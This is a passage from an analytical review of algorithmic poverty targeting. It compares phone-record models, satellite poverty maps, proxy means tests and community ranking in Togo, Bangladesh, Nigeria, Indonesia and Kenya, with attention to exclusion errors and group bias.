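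The last of these figures reflects how poverty was labelled more than it reflects the phone data. Even a programme that measured every family's consumption would have missed more than half of the families that villagers and officials considered ultra-poor.

On average, the ultra-poor families that the phone model missed had better food security, better access to banking and better mental health for the main woman in the household than the families it found. Its worst errors were therefore less common than its 58 percent exclusion rate might suggest. The phone model, the asset index and measured consumption made the same mistakes only slightly more often than they would have by chance, so combining all three ranked households more accurately than using any one alone.

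These results cover only families with phones. In the full survey, 72 percent of ultra-poor households owned a phone, compared with 88 percent of other households. Aiken and colleagues simulated a programme with access to every phone company's records and tested two rules for households without a phone. One ranked these households last, which made phone-based selection barely better than a lottery. The programme had places for only 5.5 percent of households, so phone owners filled them all and every ultra-poor family without a phone was excluded.

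Selecting households without phones first seemed to restore the method's accuracy to a level close to that of assets or consumption, but this result is an average over programmes of every possible size. About 16 percent of households had no phone, nearly three times the number of places in the actual programme, so the rule would have drawn all recipients by lot from those households without using the phone records. The rule would also have been easy to cheat, as the researchers note, because a family can hide a phone.

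### Bangladesh, and who was selected there

*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* reports the most direct comparison with other methods, from Cox's Bazar, a coastal district of Bangladesh that hosts large numbers of Rohingya refugees. Researchers listed 106,000 households in 201 villages, measured consumption in 5,006 of them, and obtained records from all four phone companies for those that consented. In 180 neighbourhoods they also held meetings where residents ranked one another's households. GiveDirectly then paid about 22,000 households selected by the phone model.

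The aim was to reach the poorest 21 percent. The phone model found 32 percent of these households, the community meetings 26 percent, a ten-question scorecard 42 percent and a PMT 52 percent. A lottery would have found 21 percent. These figures contradict GiveDirectly's summary of the pilot, in which it wrote that phone-based selection "matched survey-based methods". Combining the phone features with the PMT's traits did not improve on the PMT alone, whereas combining sources helped in Afghanistan.

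The results differ from Togo's partly because Cox's Bazar is a small area where households differ less than across a whole country. The PMT also explained only 38 percent of the variation in consumption there. The two studies also treated households with no usable phone records differently. The Bangladesh researchers kept these households, 6 percent of the total, in the test and ranked them last, whereas in Togo they had dropped out of the sample.

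To see whom each method favoured, the researchers compared households with the same consumption and otherwise similar traits. The table shows how many percentage points each trait added to a household's chance of selection.

| Trait | Phone records | PMT | Community meeting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Female head | +0.8 | +6.7 | +3.6 |
| Head from a minority | −7.2 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| Widowed head | −3.4 | −3.1 | +11.8 |
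| Household owns a phone | +32.0 | +1.1 | −6.5 |
| Larger household (by one standard deviation) | −0.3 | +15.5 | −2.3 |

Three of these differences are too large to attribute to chance. Meetings favoured widows and the PMT favoured large households, much as in Indonesia. Phone-based selection favoured phone owners because the researchers had ranked everyone else last.

The evidence on minorities is unsettled. The estimate of −7.2 points has a margin of error of about 14, so the data are compatible with anything from a small advantage to a disadvantage of 21 points, which would exclude nearly all minority households from a programme that selects 21 percent. Rank correlations within groups show that phone records ranked minority households somewhat less accurately than others. Group B is in the same position, and a calibrated formula tends to miss its poor members. This test covered only 1,252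 households of all kinds, and a study would need many more minority households to show whether phone records missed the poor ones in this way. For households headed by women, the margin of error is about 8 points, so a large bias against them is less likely.

Among phone owners, the method tended to select households that made few calls and sent few texts. It was also slightly more likely to select households that their neighbours did not know well. In Niger, an individual committee was more likely to overlook poor households that were not well known, so phone records may help with this weakness of community ranking.

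Households without phones in this survey consumed more per person on average ($6.49 a day) than households with phones ($6.15). GiveDirectly, however, warns that phone ownership in Bangladesh is lowest among women, disabled people and the very poorest. Both can be true because the survey counted a household as owning a phone if any member did. Only 4 percent of households, roughly 200 in the sample, had no phone. Their average consumption is weak evidence about people who lack their own phone but live in a household that has one, such as a disabled woman who depends on her brother's phone.

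The researchers defend phone-based selection mainly on cost. Once a model exists, scoring another household costs almost nothing, while a PMT interview cost $1.25 in Bangladesh and typically costs about $4. They calculated the welfare gain from each method, with extra weight for the poorest, as a percentage of the gain from perfect selection. In Bangladesh, the PMT reached 58.5 percent and phone records 45.1 percent. In Togo, phone records did slightly better than the PMT, at 68.1 percent to 65.7 percent, because the programme spread a similar budget over twice as many households. From these results, they estimate that phone records would be the better choice in the 10 to 30 percent of countries with the smallest aid budgets per household.

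The upper end of that range relies on the Togo data, which leave out households without phones. Those households would gain nothing from a programme that used phones to select and pay recipients, and in Togo they were much poorer than households with phones. Counting them would lower the welfare gain from phone records, perhaps by more than the 2.4 points that separate the two methods.

Residents of Cox's Bazar preferred the community meetings to the phone-based selection. In a later survey of 1,100 households, 79 percent called the community's selection fair, compared with 45 percent for the phone-based one. Few understood how the phone programme had chosen people, and none of the respondents in ten randomly selected answers could explain it. The comparison is rough because the phone programme paid about $300 and the community one about $9, the payments came months apart, and the researchers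 had explained almost nothing about the model. But people who were left out without knowing the basis for the decision had no way to check or dispute it.

### What phone records can and cannot predict

*Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) applies the same analysis to data from four countries. The data cover 528 rural households from Balkh, 5,469 people from Malawi's five largest cities, and national samples of 773 people in Côte d'Ivoire and 4,345 in Togo. The table gives the lowest and highest correlation between predicted and actual values across the four countries.

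| Outcome | Correlation |
|---|---:|
| Asset index | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Multidimensional poverty | 0.29 to 0.57 |
| Consumption | 0.09 to 0.54 |
| Household size | 0.13 to 0.34 |
| Mental health | 0.01 to 0.23 |
| Food security | 0.04 to 0.17 |
| Income | −0.01 to 0.03 |

Phone records predict lasting wealth best and recent hardship worst. A designer who picks the label the model predicts most accurately will therefore pick assets, and will tend to miss families that own a decent house but have just lost their income or run short of food. After a flood or a lockdown, the aid may be meant for those families. In Togo, Aiken and colleagues had suggested that phone data might one day identify people whose consumption had suddenly dropped. The low correlations for food security and income make that look difficult, although each of the four surveys was done only once and so could not test whether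 changes in phone use reveal changes in living standards.

Accuracy also depends on how mixed the population is. In Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, predictions of the asset index had correlations of 0.44 to 0.60 in the national samples, 0.33 to 0.51 among urban people and 0.32 to 0.37 among rural people. The predictions therefore account for 19–36 percent of the variation nationally but 10–14 percent among rural people (the squares of the correlations). A national model gets much of its accuracy from distinguishing towns from villages, which doesn't help in choosing between two families in the same village.

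Some of the fall may come from training on fewer people. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 1,000 to 2,000 interviews and slowly after that, and the whole Côte d'Ivoire sample was smaller than this. But Togo's sample was not that small, and its national correlation fell furthest. A ministry that reads a national accuracy figure before launching a rural programme can expect a markedly worse ranking than the figure suggests. All four samples consist of phone subscribers, so even the rural correlations don't cover people without phones.

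## Poverty maps made from satellite images

Satellite images cover every village, including those where nobody owns a phone. They don't show what each family consumes, so a map made from them gives everyone in a place the same score. Governments mostly use such maps to decide where a programme should operate, as Togo did when it picked its 100 poorest cantons.

### How a map is made

The label comes from a household survey, in most countries a Demographic and Health Survey. Interviewers visit small clusters of households, each roughly a village or an urban neighbourhood, and record what people own. Researchers turn the answers into an asset index and average it over each cluster. Surveys leave large gaps, and Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Poverty Mapping* that they are often sparse where deprivation is worst.

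In their satellite study, Aiken and colleagues made maps of ten countries: Colombia, Honduras, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Peru, the Philippines and the United States. They worked as follows:

1. They described each one-kilometre tile of a 2019 image with 4,000 numbers. A computer slides thousands of small random patterns across the tile and records how strongly the pixels match each one. Nobody chose the patterns with poverty in mind, so the same features serve every country.
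2. They averaged these numbers over the tiles that cover each surveyed area.
3. On a random 75 percent of the areas, they fitted a ridge regression of wealth on the image features. Ridge regression penalizes large weights, so that 4,000 features don't simply fit chance patterns.
4. They predicted wealth in the other 25 percent and compared the predictions with the survey. They repeated the exercise with 100 random splits.
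5. They simulated a programme that gave aid to the fifth of areas with the lowest predicted wealth.

A government that uses such a map applies the fitted weights to places that no survey has visited.

### Town and country

The maps ranked areas fairly well across whole countries and usually less well within towns or within the countryside. The table gives the range across the ten countries. In the last two rows, the simulated programme targets the poorest fifth of only urban areas or only rural areas. Choosing areas at random would find 20 percent of the targeted areas in every row.

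| Areas compared | Rank correlation with survey wealth | Share of the poorest fifth found |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whole country | 0.71 to 0.83 | 54% to 71% |
| Urban areas only | 0.51 to 0.74 | 46% to 65% |
| Rural areas only | 0.40 to 0.82 | 38% to 73% |

In every country, the correlation fell by more than 0.09 in urban areas, rural areas or both. Rural areas were harder to rank in Colombia, Peru and the United States, and urban areas were harder in the other seven countries.

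A map can predict wealth well across a whole country but much less well within its urban or rural areas. Suppose half of all areas are urban, with an average wealth of +0.7, and half are rural, with an average of −0.7, on a scale where the total variance is 1. The difference between the urban and rural averages then accounts for 0.49 of the variance, and differences within the two groups account for 0.51. A map that only distinguished urban from rural areas would have a correlation of 0.70 with wealth, but it could not rank villages by wealth. If the map also explained 30 percent of the variance within each group, its R² would be 0.49 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.64, which is a national correlation of 0.80. The correlation within rural areas would be only √0.3, or 0.55.

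Aiken and colleagues tested this explanation by training a second model to predict only whether an area was urban. In Honduras, the urban score had a rank correlation of 0.75 with wealth, nearly as high as the 0.82 for the wealth predictions. In Kenya, the figures were 0.55 and 0.77. But in India they were 0.26 and 0.74, and in the United States 0.24 and 0.71, so the images there must contain much information about wealth besides how built-up a place is. Phone-based predictions in Togo and Côte d'Ivoire also lost accuracy within rural areas.

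### Errors in wealth, errors in rank and places lost

In all ten countries, the predictions were on average too high for rural areas and too low for urban ones. Ru, Tennant and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial heterogeneity in machine learning-based poverty mapping*, found the same pattern in East Africa. In their tests, models designed for spatial data raised overall accuracy but barely helped in the areas where predictions had been worst.

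Shrinkage produces these signed errors when rural areas are poorer than towns, but it can leave the ranking unchanged, and so not affect who is selected under a quota. Aiken and colleagues therefore also calculated the average error in rank and counted how many places in the simulated programme went to rural areas.

| Country | Rural areas ranked on average | Rural share of places, using survey wealth | Rural share of places, using the map | Difference (points) |
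|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Peru | too rich | 97.4% | 92.4% | −4.9 |
| Colombia | too rich | 88.9% | 84.7% | −4.2 |
| Honduras | no clear error | 99.7% | 96.3% | −3.5 |
| Kenya | too rich | 90.9% | 87.6% | −3.3 |
| Nigeria | too poor | 93.1% | 90.7% | −2.4 |
| Mexico | too rich | 90.2% | 88.5% | −1.7 |
| Indonesia | no clear error | 97.8% | 96.5% | −1.3 |
| India | too rich | 100.0% | 99.3% | −0.7 |
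| United States | too poor | 50.0% | 52.1% | +2.1 |
| Philippines | too poor | 90.3% | 93.6% | +3.3 |

The signed error has the same direction in every row, so it does not show that the Philippines and the United States differ from the rest. The rank error is more informative, correctly predicting which side loses places in seven of the eight countries where it is clear.

Nigeria is the exception. The map ranks its rural areas as slightly poorer than they are, yet gives them too few places. This can happen because the average covers all rural areas, while a quota depends only on those near the cutoff. Suppose there are places for the two poorest of ten areas, and the rural ones have true ranks 1, 2, 5, 6 and 9, counting from the poorest. The map swaps the rural area at 2 with the urban area at 3, the rural area at 5 with the urban area at 4, and the rural area at 9 with the urban area at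 8. Two rural areas move one rank towards the poor end and one moves one rank away, so on average the map ranks rural areas as too poor. But only the swap between 2 and 3 crosses the cutoff, and it leaves rural areas with one place instead of two. An auditor of a quota should therefore look at errors around the cutoff, which neither average isolates.

A small difference in the last column can be a large share of the smaller group's places. In the Philippines, urban areas should receive 9.7 percent of the places but receive 6.4 percent. Because the programme has as many places as there are poor areas, it must miss at least a third of the poor urban areas, even if every urban area it selects is poor. In Peru, the difference is larger, at 4.9 points, but it means that the programme must miss at least 5 percent of the poor rural areas.

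To see whether any inaccurate map would cause these imbalances, the researchers added random noise to the true wealth figures until they were as inaccurate as the satellite predictions. Noise blurs the ranking and moves both urban and rural areas towards the middle, so it made rural areas look too rich in the Philippines and the United States as well. The satellite maps made rural areas in those two countries look too poor. General inaccuracy cannot explain that error, but the confusion of poor urban districts with richer ones can. The evidence for this explanation is good in the United States, where the countryside tended to receive more surplus places in random splits whose wealth predictions more closely resembled the urban scores (a correlation of 0.47). In the Philippines, the correlation was only 0.19, which is hard to distinguish from chance with 100 splits.

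### What recalibration achieved

Aiken and colleagues tried two corrections. The first, mean calibration, adds one constant to urban predictions and another to rural ones, so that each group's average matches its average in the training survey. This raised the rural share of places in every country. It helped in most of the countries where rural areas had received too few places, but it overshot in Mexico and could worsen the imbalance in the Philippines and the United States, where rural areas already had too many. National R² rose by 0.00 to 0.02, so fit alone would have given no reason to reject the correction in any country.

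The second correction gives towns and countryside separate quotas, each set to its share of the poor areas in the training survey. The resulting allocations were statistically indistinguishable from the correct ones in all ten countries. This result was almost guaranteed because the training and test areas were random parts of the same survey. The quotas could be wrong if they came from an old survey or one from a neighbouring country.

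Both corrections require knowing which areas are urban everywhere the map is used. With a classification predicted from the images instead of the official one, mean calibration brought no significant improvement in most countries, and separate quotas brought none. Yet the model that predicts the classification distinguishes urban from rural areas well. Given one of each, it scored the urban area higher 79 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the country. The corrections probably fail because the wealth model and the urban model make errors in the same places, so a poor town that looks like a village from above gets both the wrong wealth score and the wrong classification.

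Neither correction changes how areas rank within the towns or within the countryside, so the right number of places can still go to the wrong districts.

### Perfect area data in Nigeria

Even a perfectly accurate map would leave out some poor people, because it is used to select places, not individuals. The evidence comes from Nigeria, where the government wanted to send emergency cash during the pandemic but had no national register of poor households. In *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps*, Smythe and Blumenstock (2022) compared ways of choosing among the country's 8,808 wards, assuming everyone in a chosen ward would receive the same payment. The latest Demographic and Health Survey had reached only 13.8 percent of wards, but an existing poverty map covered all of them. That map was made mainly from satellite images, using a model trained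 on the survey.

The researchers tested each method against a separate survey of 22,110 households. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a poor household's ward ranks as poorer than a non-poor household's ward, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The map scored 0.87. The older survey scored 0.81 when the researchers filled in unvisited wards with the average of the surrounding area. Choosing wards with the test survey itself, as a stand-in for perfect area data, scored 0.93.

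The gap between 1 and 0.93 is error from paying whole wards, and the gap between 0.93 and 0.87 is error from the map. Paying whole wards probably accounts for a larger share of the error than these figures show. The grading survey interviewed about 11 households in each ward it visited, and data from the same households were used both to choose the wards and to grade the choice, which inflates the 0.93.

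Smythe and Blumenstock then compared each group's share of the payments with its share of poor households, for a programme that covered 10 percent of the population. Even with the perfect area data, households headed by Hausa speakers, who make up 40 percent of Nigerians, received more than their share, and those headed by Igbo speakers, who make up 11 percent, received less. Households headed by women also received less than their share under every method. The satellite map and the older survey produced similar gaps.

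Even accurate data can have this effect. Suppose 1,000 households of one group live in wards where 70 percent of people are poor, 1,000 households of another live in wards where 30 percent are, and the programme can pay 1,000 households. Starting with the poorest wards, it pays everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. The second group contains 30 percent of the poor, and all of them miss out even though the ward poverty rates are exactly right. Selecting households within wards could help these families, but better images would not.

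Part of the Hausa surplus may have a cause other than the use of wards. The comparison used each group's share of all poor households, which make up about 40 percent of the population, but the programme had places for only 10 percent. If Hausa speakers are more common among the very poorest, a programme that chose the poorest households one by one would also pay them more than their share of all the poor. The group results therefore show that the map did not create the gaps, but they do not show that the use of wards created all of them.

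The government adopted the map, and in January 2021 it began paying the first of a planned one million recipients in a programme for the urban poor. In the ten-country study, a similar map of Nigeria ranked urban areas less accurately than rural ones.

### Whether a good fit picks the right areas

Researchers usually judge a poverty map by its R² or its correlation with a survey, but a programme needs the map to identify the poorest areas. *Beyond Point Predictions* (Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) shows that a map can have a high R² and still misclassify many areas. Its model of neighbourhood wealth in 38 African countries has an R² of 0.75, near the top of the published range. But the interval that should contain a neighbourhood's true wealth 90 percent of the time is typically 28.7 points wide on a scale of 0 to 100. For a neighbourhood near the average, an interval that wide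 runs from homes with basic floors and few possessions to homes with a television and a refrigerator. With a poverty line at 20 points, the model placed 20 percent of poor neighbourhoods above the line and 13 percent of other neighbourhoods below it.

Pettersson and colleagues propose that a programme act on the map only where the interval lies clearly on one side of the line and survey the rest. With both error rates capped at 5 percent, the programme could classify 69 percent of neighbourhoods from the map. In simulated programmes, poorer rural areas mostly received aid directly, while many urban and suburban areas needed a survey first. The cap applies to the average across groups, so errors within one group can exceed it. If nine-tenths of poor neighbourhoods are rural, a programme could wrongly exclude 2 percent of the poor rural neighbourhoods and 32 percent of the poor urban ones and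 still meet the 5 percent cap.

The usual checks on poverty maps can favour the wrong map. In *Poverty Mapping in the Age of Machine Learning*, Corral Rodas, Henderson and Segovia Juarez (2023) treated a very large Mexican survey as a full census, so that they knew each municipality's true poverty rate. They drew 500 samples from it, made maps from each, and found that comparing maps with survey estimates gave misleading advice about which map was best. They give two reasons in the World Bank's *Can machine learning help us create a better poverty map?*: survey estimates for small areas are noisy, and correlations ignore systematic bias. If a map put every poverty rate ten points too low, its correlation would not change, but a programme with a fixed cutoff would leave out many municipalities. In the Mexican test, maps that used only public geographic data did poorly against the true rates,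 while maps that used census data could match traditional methods.

*Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) evaluates maps of Sri Lanka by the areas they select. The study combined phone records, satellite images and other geographic data to rank 13,985 small divisions, and treated an asset index from the 2012 census as the truth. Its results show how much a single national figure can leave out. The combined map had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the index and found 83 percent of the poorest quarter of divisions, compared with 45 percent for a ranking by darkness at night. But when used to select the 100 poorest divisions, it found only 55 percent of them. The study does not compare each model's fit with its selections, so it doesn't show how often the best-fitting model makes worse selections.

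The best model also changed with the number of places to be found. Using only satellite and geographic data, a random forest found 51 percent of the 500 poorest divisions, while a single small decision tree found 60 percent. The forest was slightly better at finding the 25 poorest districts, which are larger than divisions. The study gives no margins of error for these figures.

Location affected accuracy more than the choice of model did. When Algama and colleagues trained the model on eight provinces and tested it on the ninth, it found 94 percent of the poorest quarter in Western Province, which includes the capital, and 46 percent in the war-damaged Northern Province. Errors were also about 11 percent larger in the third of divisions that differed most from their neighbours than in the third that differed least. Divisions that differ from their neighbours can be poor pockets in prosperous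 districts or rich pockets in poor ones.

The rank correlation was 0.52 within urban areas and 0.76 within rural ones. The label may partly explain this gap. The researchers trained their models to recognise divisions below a cutoff on the asset index, and all 1,925 divisions below it were rural, so the training data contained no urban areas labelled poor. The asset index also ranks districts differently from consumption. Of the 25 districts with the most consumption poverty, only 17 are among the 25 poorest by assets. An audit that used the same cutoff would find no excluded urban areas in Sri Lanka, because none falls below it.

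## Who was left out of programmes that ran

Most of the error rates so far describe what a formula or a map would have done. Once a programme has paid people for a while, researchers can check whom it reached, but every source they might use has gaps. Interviewers in a national survey can ask households which benefits they receive, but they meet few recipients of a small programme and seldom learn why a family missed out. Government agencies sometimes publish an error rate for their formula, but it covers only the predictions, not what happened during registration. Complaints come only from people who know about a decision, believe they can change it and have the time to try. Journalists and human rights groups can find out how officials made their choices, but the families they interview are not a random sample.

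### Coverage surveys in 25 countries

Kidd and Athias (2020), in *Hit and Miss*, compared 42 benefit schemes and registries in 25 low- and middle-income countries, using household surveys that recorded both living standards and who received the benefit. They subtracted the benefit from recipients' consumption or income, because the money would otherwise make recipients look too well off. For each scheme, they then ranked the category of households it was meant for, such as those with children. If a scheme covered 10 percent of households in that category, the poorest 10 percent counted as its intended recipients.

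Twenty-nine of the schemes and registries were aimed at the poor and covered less than a quarter of their category. Their exclusion errors ranged from 44 percent in Brazil's Bolsa Família to 97 percent in a public works programme in Rwanda. Twelve had exclusion errors above 70 percent, and only six reached more than half of their intended recipients. The review's summary gives the number above 70 percent as 12 out of 25, almost certainly a figure left over from the 2019 edition. The 2020 edition added four schemes from Bangladesh, Colombia and Sri Lanka, and no scheme from those countries exceeded 70 percent.

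The 19 schemes and registries that used a PMT had an average error of 60 percent, and Kidd and Athias conclude that governments should discard the method. Both work for Development Pathways, a consultancy that had already co-published *Exclusion by design*, in which Kidd and colleagues argued against PMTs.

These error rates understate how many people the schemes left out. Their denominator is the number of intended recipients, which always equals the number of actual recipients, so a scheme that chose perfectly would have an error of zero however small its budget. The rates also omit people whom a scheme failed to enrol. If a government has money for 300 families but only the 100 poorest manage to sign up, the error is zero, even though another 200 families should have received money.

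In other respects, the measure can overstate errors. It is based on consumption or income for every scheme, but Ethiopia's Productive Safety Net Programme was meant for households that were chronically short of food. Some of the families counted as errors there may have met the programme's own criteria. The surveys also recorded living standards months or years after selection, so a family that was poor when it enrolled but had since recovered is counted as an error.

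### How much a small budget explains

A defender of these schemes can reply that they missed poor people mainly because they had little money. Premand and Schnitzer reached a similar conclusion in Niger. Suppose that 30 percent of people are poor and a programme can pay 10 percent. Even a perfect method then leaves out two-thirds of the poor. Whenever the programme is smaller than the poor population,

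lowest possible exclusion error = 1 − (share of people paid ÷ share who are poor)

If half of the recipients turn out not to be poor, the programme reaches 5 of every 30 poor people and misses 83 percent of them. Even perfect selection would miss 67 percent, because the budget covers only 10 of every 30. The rest of the shortfall comes from selection errors. A lottery with the same budget would miss 90 percent.

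Kidd and Athias also measured how many of the poorest fifth each scheme missed, and they acknowledge that the reply applies directly to that figure. It does not apply in the same way to the error among intended recipients, because a smaller budget means fewer intended recipients. But a small budget still makes that error harder to avoid. A lottery that pays 7 percent of households misses 93 percent of the poorest 7 percent, while one that pays 84 percent misses only 16 percent of the poorest 84 percent. In the table, the lottery column and the last column follow from each scheme's coverage.

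| Scheme | Coverage | Intended recipients missed | Missed by a lottery | Poorest fifth missed | Lowest possible |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| South Africa, Old Age Grant | 84% | 8% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Philippines, Pantawid | 23% | 48% | 77% | 46% | 0% |
| Kenya, Hunger Safety Net | 20% | 69% | 80% | 69% | 0% |
| Brazil, Bolsa Família | 14% | 44% | 86% | 51% | 30% |
| Vietnam, Poor List | 11% | 49% | 89% | 63% | 45% |
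| Pakistan, Benazir Income Support | 8% | 73% | 92% | 79% | 60% |
| Indonesia, Program Keluarga Harapan | 7% | 82% | 93% | 85% | 65% |
| Guatemala, Mi Bono Seguro | 7% | 96% | 93% | 95% | 65% |
| Ghana, LEAP | 1% | 95% | 99% | 97% | 95% |

The budget explains almost all of the exclusion of the poorest fifth in Ghana, about three-quarters of it in Pakistan, and none of it in the Philippines or in Kenya's Hunger Safety Net Programme. Coverage also explains most of the difference between Brazil's exclusion error of 44 percent and South Africa's of 8 percent, since each scheme misses about half as many people as a lottery of the same size would. Guatemala's scheme did slightly worse than a lottery, but this may be due to chance, because the scheme is so small that a survey includes few of its recipients.

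Errors also varied widely within countries. Brazil gives each municipality a quota based on its number of poor households, so Bolsa Família covers 28 percent of households in the poor North-East and less than 5 percent in the richer South. It missed almost 80 percent of its intended recipients in Santa Catarina, a southern state, and Mexico's Prospera missed nearly 90 percent in some places. Low coverage makes high errors likely in such regions, and these errors exclude poor families who have better-off neighbours.

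Official reports often give a more flattering figure, the share of recipients who are fairly poor. Kidd and Athias cite two findings about Indonesia's Program Keluarga Harapan, which pays poor families with children. The World Bank reported that 70 percent of recipients were in the poorest 40 percent of the population. Another study found that the programme missed 93 percent of its target group, then the poorest 5 percent. Both findings can be true. A lottery of the same size would have drawn 40 percent of its recipients from the poorest 40 percent and missed 95 percent of the target group. The programme therefore avoided richer families much better than a lottery would have, but it was hardly better at finding the very poorest.

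### Indonesia's registry and the people who complained

Indonesia has since merged three databases into one national registry, known as DTSEN, so a mistake about a family can now carry over from one programme to another. In July 2026 the registry held 290 million individual records and 96 million family records (Jumar, *BPS Sebut Angka Desil Bukan Penghasilan Absolut*, 2026). The statistics agency, BPS, sorts families into ten equal groups, or deciles, from poorest to richest. It ranks them by estimated spending, not income, using more than 30 variables, according to a deputy at the agency in Metro TV's *BPS Ungkap Penyebab DTSEN Tidak Gunakan Pendapatan dan Perubahan Desil* (2026). BPS stresses that a record does not entitle anyone to aid, because each programme sets its own criteria (Harian Jogja, *Masuk DTSEN Bukan Jaminan Memperoleh Bansos, Ini Penjelasan BPS*, 2026).

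*Social aid exclusion errors spur call for bigger data registry budget* (Khalisha, 2026) reported that BPS had acknowledged a 23 percent error rate in the model that estimates household spending. An error rate for such a model can mean several things, so this figure should not be read as the share of poor families left out.

If the 23 percent figure is the average gap between predicted and actual spending, the model is unusually accurate. If log spending follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.7, which is roughly what Indonesia's level of inequality implies, an average gap of that size means that the model explains about 80 percent of the variation. The PMTs that Brown and colleagues simulated in Africa explained 53 percent on average. Even so, if the model overestimated the spending of a family at the 20th percentile by 23 percent, it would place the family at about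 the 29th percentile and exclude it from a programme for the poorest fifth.

Now suppose that 23 percent is the share of all families that the model puts on the wrong side of a cutoff. If a fifth of families are poor and the programme selects a fifth, half of the misclassified families are poor families that missed out. They make up 11.5 percent of all families, so the exclusion error is about 58 percent. The figure doesn't show which families the model misclassifies on either reading.

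The public learned about some of them from complaints. CNN Indonesia's *BPS Mutakhirkan Data Timbul, Tukang Bentor DIY yang Viral Ber-Desil 9* (2026) describes the case of Timbul, who drives a motorised rickshaw in the Yogyakarta region. He moved from the poorest decile to the second richest, and BPS checked and updated his record after his case spread online. *Salah Desil Bisa Kehilangan Bansos, Ternyata Ini Biang Keroknya* (Wibowo, 2026) reports two general explanations from Yusuf Rendy Manilet, an economist at the research group CORE. An inherited house still counts as an asset after its owner loses a job, much like the brick house of the elderly Zambian couple. Deciles are also relative, so a family can move up because other people's purchasing power has changed, even if its own circumstances haven't.

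Harian Jogja's *Desil DTSEN Bisa Berubah, Warga Menunggu Data Diperbarui* (2026) reports that 3,283 residents of Surabaya, a city of about three million, complained about their decile. That is about one resident in 900, far fewer than even a very good formula would misplace. The number of complaints depends at least as much on who complains as on who has the wrong decile. CNN Indonesia's *Cara Sanggah Data Desil yang Tak Sesuai, Bisakah Lewat WA?* (2026) describes a phone app that is one of the official ways to dispute a decile, but the app is little use to a family without a smartphone.

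Complaints can even be more common in the group where the formula makes fewer errors. The formula in the earlier example missed 30 percent of the poor in group X and 55 percent in group Y. Suppose 10 percent of the people it wrongly excludes in X complain, but only 4 percent of those in Y, perhaps because fewer of them can read the notice. For every 1,000 poor people in each group, officials then receive 30 complaints from X and 22 from Y. If they use complaints to decide where to look for errors, they will start with X, although the formula misses more of the poor in Y.

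Maharda (2026), in *Getting social assistance targeting right*, argues that the complaints are a reason to refine the registry, not abandon it. That is reasonable, but correcting the records of people who complain does little for others the same formula has misplaced. After it finishes a census, the government plans to review how it sets deciles, according to Siswanto (2026), in *Pemerintah Bakal Kaji Ulang Penentuan Desil*.

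### Kenya's health contributions

In Kenya, the designers of a PMT relied on complaints to correct its errors. The Social Health Authority (SHA) took over public health insurance in October 2024. Workers without a payslip, who make up 83 percent of the workforce, must contribute 2.75 percent of their household's income, and at least 300 shillings (about $2.30) a month. SHA uses the PMT to estimate that income from a questionnaire about housing, possessions and family. In Jordan, where an algorithm chooses who receives cash transfers, an error can deprive a poor family of its payment. A Kenyan family whose income is overestimated is billed too much, and loses its insurance if it cannot pay.

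Lighthouse Reports' *A new AI system determines healthcare costs in Kenya* explains how journalists rebuilt the formula. SHA disclosed the formula's 43 variables, but not their weights, after Kenya's ombudsman ordered it to respond. The journalists obtained the 2021 survey of 17,000 households that SHA had used to train the model. They fitted one regression to 80 percent of the urban households and another to 80 percent of the rural households, then tested each on the rest. The urban regression explained 66 percent of the variation in consumption, and the rural one explained 46 percent.

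The rebuilt formula overestimated consumption for 80 percent of the poorest households and underestimated it for more than 60 percent of the richest. It missed 39 percent of the households in the poorest two-fifths and more than half of those in the poorest quarter. A lottery would have missed 60 percent and 75 percent, respectively.

Shrinkage should cause large overcharges. Because R² is 0.46, a rural household 1.5 standard deviations below the mean is predicted to be only about 0.7 standard deviations below it. If log consumption has a standard deviation of 0.7 here too, the poorer household pays on average about 1.8 times what it owes, and one equally far above the mean pays a little over half of what it owes. One family in the survey, an elderly farmer and his wife in Murang'a County who sometimes skipped meals, would have paid more than 2.5 times the correct amount, partly because they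 owned a radio and a covered toilet.

Lighthouse Reports also compared groups, which it says few if any studies of PMTs have done. The formula was more likely to classify poor households as non-poor if they had electricity, lived in a richer county, consisted mostly of women, or had a head who had finished secondary school. In Kenya, households with electricity and households made up mostly of women are less often poor than others, so the formula tends to miss the poor members of better-off groups, as in the earlier example that included the group variable.

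The journalists' version may differ from the one in use, because SHA may have cleaned the data or adjusted the results without disclosing it. Applicants also fill in the form themselves, and some may hide possessions, which would lower their bills. But the direction of the error follows from the regression method, and SHA's consultants had warned about it.

Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026) describes that warning. Just before the launch, the consultancy IDinsight called the system "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". It found that the survey was out of date and contained too many middle-income households and very few from the poorest areas. IDinsight proposed sorting households into low, middle and high incomes before predicting a narrower band, and estimated that this would improve predictions for low-income households by 7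 percent. When Lighthouse Reports tested the change on the 2021 survey, the share of low-income households in the correct band fell from 54 to 47 percent. SHA later said it was still using the original formula.

David Khaoya, a health economist who helped develop the system, told Africa Uncensored that the designers had to choose between undercharging richer households and overcharging poorer ones. According to him, the government chose to overcharge the poor. A rich person who pays too little "will never own up", he said, whereas a poor person who pays too much can appeal.

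Appeals correct errors in only one direction, and they work only if poor families can tell that their bill is wrong, know how to appeal and can manage until a decision comes. SHA has not published the weights, so a family cannot check which answer raised its bill. A family that needs hospital treatment this week may be unable to wait for a review.

SHA replied to the investigation in May 2026. Its main figure, as Bosire reports in *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*, was that 92 percent of informal households owe 850 shillings or less a month (45 percent owe 300 to 500 shillings and 47 percent owe 501 to 850). SHA also pointed out that contributions under the old system took up to 5 percent of an informal worker's income but as little as 0.17 percent of a high earner's. It promised faster appeals and said that the government pays the whole contribution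 for the poorest.

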